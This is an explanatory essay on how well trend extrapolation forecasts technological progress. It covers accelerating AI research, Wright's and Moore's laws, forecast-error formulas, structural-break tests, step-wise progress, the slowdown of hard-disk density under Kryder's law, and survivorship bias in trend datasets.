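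A forecast can depend heavily on whether research keeps speeding up. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. The next doubling takes about nine months, the one after about four, and progress becomes infinite in less than a year and a half. If the speed instead stays at twice the old rate, the same period brings less than three years' worth of progress. Both versions fit a single year of progress at double speed.

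Infinite progress is impossible, so in the first version some limit would have to slow it, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast for computing assumed similar feedback, and the acceleration he predicted did not happen. But the feedback he assumed was much less direct, since computers helped human designers but did not propose designs themselves.

According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the speed-up is only about a year old. A limit that takes effect at four times the old speed might not be visible at twice the old speed.

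Forecasters had not expected even the present speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted AI would speed up progress by only 1.15–1.3× in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. He also puts METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of AI automating AI research that many readers had considered extreme.

The same scenario was far too optimistic on another measure, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Naam compared its projections with results from real work at OpenAI and Google, and the projected lengths were 111 and 114 times the companies' own figures. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

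## How well extrapolation has worked across many technologies

Famous trends are a poor sample for judging extrapolation, because people remember the ones that lasted unusually long or ended abruptly. Several research teams have instead collected dozens of trends and hindcast each one, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

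### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, solar power and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas for predicting these costs. The simplest was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft costs, in which cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The other four used annual production, the previous year's cumulative production or a combination of two predictors.

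Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two, proposed by William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. The choice among the remaining five formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because the production of nearly every technology had grown roughly exponentially. If cost falls at a logarithmic rate μ a year while cumulative production grows at a rate r, both laws describe the same history:

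cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−μ/r)

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when production growth changes. In the data Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the cost of solar panels fell at a rate of 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318. If production growth halved, Moore's law would still predict a 70% fall in cost over ten years, while Wright's law would predict a 45% fall. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such changes to find out which law forecasts cost better when they happen.

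Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws again on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they used the production figures that actually followed, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

In the 2013 study, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. If it starts at 0.2, it reaches 0.45 after ten years, so the logarithmic error grows about fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.20. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecasts of the cost of electricity from household solar panels to be wrong by a factor of about two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

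The dataset includes every series the researchers could find that had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data and kept the same unit throughout. This rule excludes technologies that failed within a decade and trends that continued only under a different metric.

### A formula for the forecast error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant average plus a random shock with variance s². The forecaster starts from the latest value and extends the average of the last m yearly changes. For a forecast t years ahead:

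error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up because nothing in the model returns the cost to its earlier trend. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which has a variance of s²/m. That error is repeated in every year of the forecast, so the term grows with t².

For a five-year forecast, the error variance is 10s² with five past changes and 6.25s² with 20. In Farmer and Lafond's data, s is 0.32 for hard disks, so a typical five-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 2.7 with five past changes and 2.2 with 20. With unlimited past data, the factor would still be about 2.0.

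Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five past changes in cost. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the larger errors to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by a similar one.

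Correcting for autocorrelation matters most for unlikely outcomes. It raises the estimated chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1% to 5%. In forecasts of more than 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

### Formulas against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both laws against expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies, they took forecasts based on information from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019. The laws' forecast ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CORDIS's summary of the research, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, reports that the laws' median forecasts were also closer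 than the experts' for five of the six technologies.

All the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, neither the experts nor the formulas had allowed for the change in drivers. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* includes the researchers' caution that they studied only one period and that the technologies were related. If the same policies helped several of the six, the test provides less evidence than six independent cases would.

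Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Asking experts about the technology itself may help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customising it needs, and researchers convert the ratings into likely rates of cost reduction. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The method could be useful for a new driver, which has no cost history to extrapolate.

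### How much of the past to use after a break

On average, longer histories gave better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond based forecasts on between 4 and 16 past changes, and errors were smallest with 16. Some of their series contained clear structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the older data harmful overall.

The choice is different when a forecaster has a reason to suspect a break in one particular trend. Suppose 20 yearly changes are available, and a change of driver five years ago altered the growth rate by d a year. For a five-year forecast, the last five changes alone give an error variance of 10s². Using all 20 lowers the variance to 6.25s², but 15 of them describe the old driver. The estimated growth rate is therefore off by three quarters of d, which puts the forecast off by 3.75d after five years:

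expected squared error with all 20 changes = 6.25s² + (3.75d)²

This equals 10s² when d is about 0.52s. For larger changes in growth, the forecaster should discard the older data.

Koomey's figures show the energy efficiency of computers doubling every 1.6 years until around 2000 and every 2.6 years after that, which means the logarithmic growth rate fell from 0.43 to 0.27 a year. Five years after the slowdown, a forecaster with 20 years of data would have predicted better using only the last five, unless yearly noise was as high as it was for hard disks.

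The forecaster must estimate d from the same noisy data. The standard error of that estimate is also 0.52s, and the two values match for any forecast length and break date. Discarding the old data therefore helps once the true change exceeds one standard error, but a change that small is hard to tell from noise. One compromise is to keep all the data and give older years less weight.

### Testing for a break

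The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a break at a known date. The forecaster fits one growth rate to all n yearly changes, then separate rates before and after the date. If E₁ is the sum of squared errors with one rate and E₂ the sum with two:

F = (E₁ − E₂) / (E₂ / (n − 2))

A large F means the extra growth rate removed much more error than noise would explain. In a long series without a break, F exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. That threshold corresponds to a difference between the rates of about two standard errors, or roughly 1.0s in the example above.

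The 5% threshold of 3.84 is valid only if the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the graph. For clock speeds, May 2004, when Intel cancelled its next Pentium 4, would be a reasonable choice. When the date is unknown, the sup-F test calculates F for each possible date, usually excluding the first and last 15% of the data, and takes the largest value. Searching many dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break, so the 5% threshold rises to about 8.7, or nearly three standard errors. A forecaster who searches for the best date but still uses 3.84 will find a break in about a third of long series that have none.

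In the example, a change in growth between 0.52s and about 1.5s is large enough to make the old data harmful but often too small for the sup-F test to detect. A test that detects no change is therefore weak evidence that what drives the trend has stayed the same.

Another method is to fit straight lines with different numbers of bends and choose between them with an information criterion, like the score that Burg and Ausubel used for chip density. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

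BIC = n × ln(E/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, E is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 100 points, it has to reduce the squared errors by about 9% to improve the score. With 15 points, it has to reduce them by 30%, but one unusual value near the end of such a short series can do that.

Accumulated shocks also cause false breaks. After a few good years, a random walk stays above its old line even if its average growth rate hasn't changed. A test that treats each year's distance from the line as independent can then falsely indicate a new trend. Testing yearly changes avoids this problem, but those changes can still be autocorrelated. With as much autocorrelation as Farmer and Lafond estimated, the F statistic comes out almost twice as large as it should.

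These problems affect some of the breaks and waves already described, including the six waves in Intel's chip density and the fitted date of April 2024 for the speed-up in AI capability. Evidence from outside the graph, such as a known change in how engineers built the product, makes a suspected break much more credible.

### Progress in steps

Many technologies go a few years without improving and then improve suddenly. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a model of this pattern called Step And Wait. It uses a technology's own history and the typical behaviour of others to estimate how large its next improvement will be and when it will arrive. For magnetic storage, the average improvement was 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, or about 42%, and the average wait was 1.25 years. For incandescent light bulbs, the average wait was almost 20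 years.

They tested the model on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, displays and data storage. They held back the last five years of data, up to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier years. The exponential in the table stands for both Moore's law and Kryder's law, its equivalent for hard disks, with a growth rate fitted to the data.

| Forecast | Median error (log scale) | Equivalent error |
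|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change | 0.24 | 27% |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 31% |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 57% |

Assuming no progress worked better than extending the exponential. When Sood and colleagues added information such as each technology's age and number of competitors, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13 and the exponential's to 0.30. With this information, however, Step And Wait only tied with several other models when error was measured relative to each technology's level.

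The no-change forecast did well partly because of how Sood and colleagues defined a technology. They counted tube and liquid-crystal monitors separately, so when one replaced the other, the old series went flat even though monitors kept improving. They also recorded only the best product on sale, which often doesn't change for years, and tested only one five-year period. Over 20 years, a no-change forecast would do much worse for anything that keeps improving.

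### Kryder's law

Kryder's law is named after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. It describes exponential growth in the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk, but sources disagree about the rate. SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, gives a doubling time of about 18 months. Sood and colleagues tested a version with a doubling time of 13 months and found that magnetic storage had actually taken 28 months to double.

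In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported that hard disk density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion, or 0.1 terabits, so it had doubled about every 23 months on average. According to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*, the standard recording method had nearly reached its limit of about 1.2 terabits per square inch by 2023. The table extends the 2005 figure to 2023.

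| Assumption | Forecast for 2023 (terabits per square inch) | Compared with 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 13 months | About 10,000 | About 8,000× too high |
| Doubling every 18 months | 410 | About 340× too high |
| Doubling every 28 months | 21 | About 17× too high |
| No change | 0.1 | 12× too low |

Even the slowest of these growth rates gave a worse forecast than assuming that density would never rise again.

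Density growth slowed because smaller bits need smaller magnetic grains, and ordinary heat can flip very small grains and erase the data. Engineers can use materials that hold their magnetism better, but these are harder to write on. Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* explains the proposed solution, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). A laser briefly heats each spot as the drive writes to it, which makes the material easier to magnetise, and the data becomes stable as the spot cools.

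The industry identified the limit and the replacement well in advance but misjudged the timing. CDRinfo's *ASTC Says 100 TB HDDs Coming in 2025* (2014) describes an industry roadmap with HAMR arriving by 2017 and density growing 30% a year. According to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014), this could mean 10 terabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives by 2025. DSHR's Blog (2025) reports growth of 8% a year and says that HAMR drives began to have a real effect only late in 2025. Seagate now advertises drives of up to 44 terabytes.

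Drive capacity grew faster than density because manufacturers filled drives with helium instead of air, which let them fit more disks into each one.

SNIA now expects density to reach 10 terabits per square inch around 2040, 15 years later than the 2014 roadmap did. To match its forecast, density would have to grow almost 40% a year from today's 1.5 terabits to 4 in 2028, and then only about 8% a year. That looks more like a jump followed by slow growth than a return to Kryder's law.

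The slowdown also upset plans that relied on the old rate. David Rosenthal warned about the common belief that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever (The Register, 2014). If the yearly cost of storage falls in line with density growth, storing something forever costs 3.5 times as much as the first year when density grows 40% a year, and 13.5 times as much when it grows 8%.

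### Trends missing from the data

Trends that stopped early rarely appear in these datasets. Suppose 100 technologies start improving, and each has a 5% chance every year of stopping for good. After 20 years, about 36 are still improving. A researcher who collects only those will find 20 years of steady progress in every one, although each still has a 23% chance of stopping within the next five years.

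Real datasets are less extreme, but they have similar biases. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, then tested forecasts from earlier years only on the improving ones. The 13 technologies they dropped included nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

Long series also count for more because they allow more forecasts. When each forecast uses the five previous yearly changes, a 40-year series allows 595 forecasts and a ten-year series only 10. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight, and when they removed half of the technologies at random. Neither check can correct for trends that nobody recorded.

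The sample is narrow in other ways. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those series come from a 1972 book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of the raw material for many chemicals. All the main datasets except Sood and colleagues' measure mostly costs. They include no series for clock speed, accelerator energy or aircraft speed, so their results provide little evidence of how often such trends stop.

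Technologies that never became practical are even less likely to appear in the data, because most of them never produce ten years of cost figures. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT Technology Review has a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies.

Famous trends can make extrapolation look more reliable than it is, even in a well-designed test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a hindcast that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. But researchers chose transistor counts after the trend had lasted over 40 years. A similar test of clock speeds, using data up to 2002, would have failed badly, because their growth stopped about two years later.
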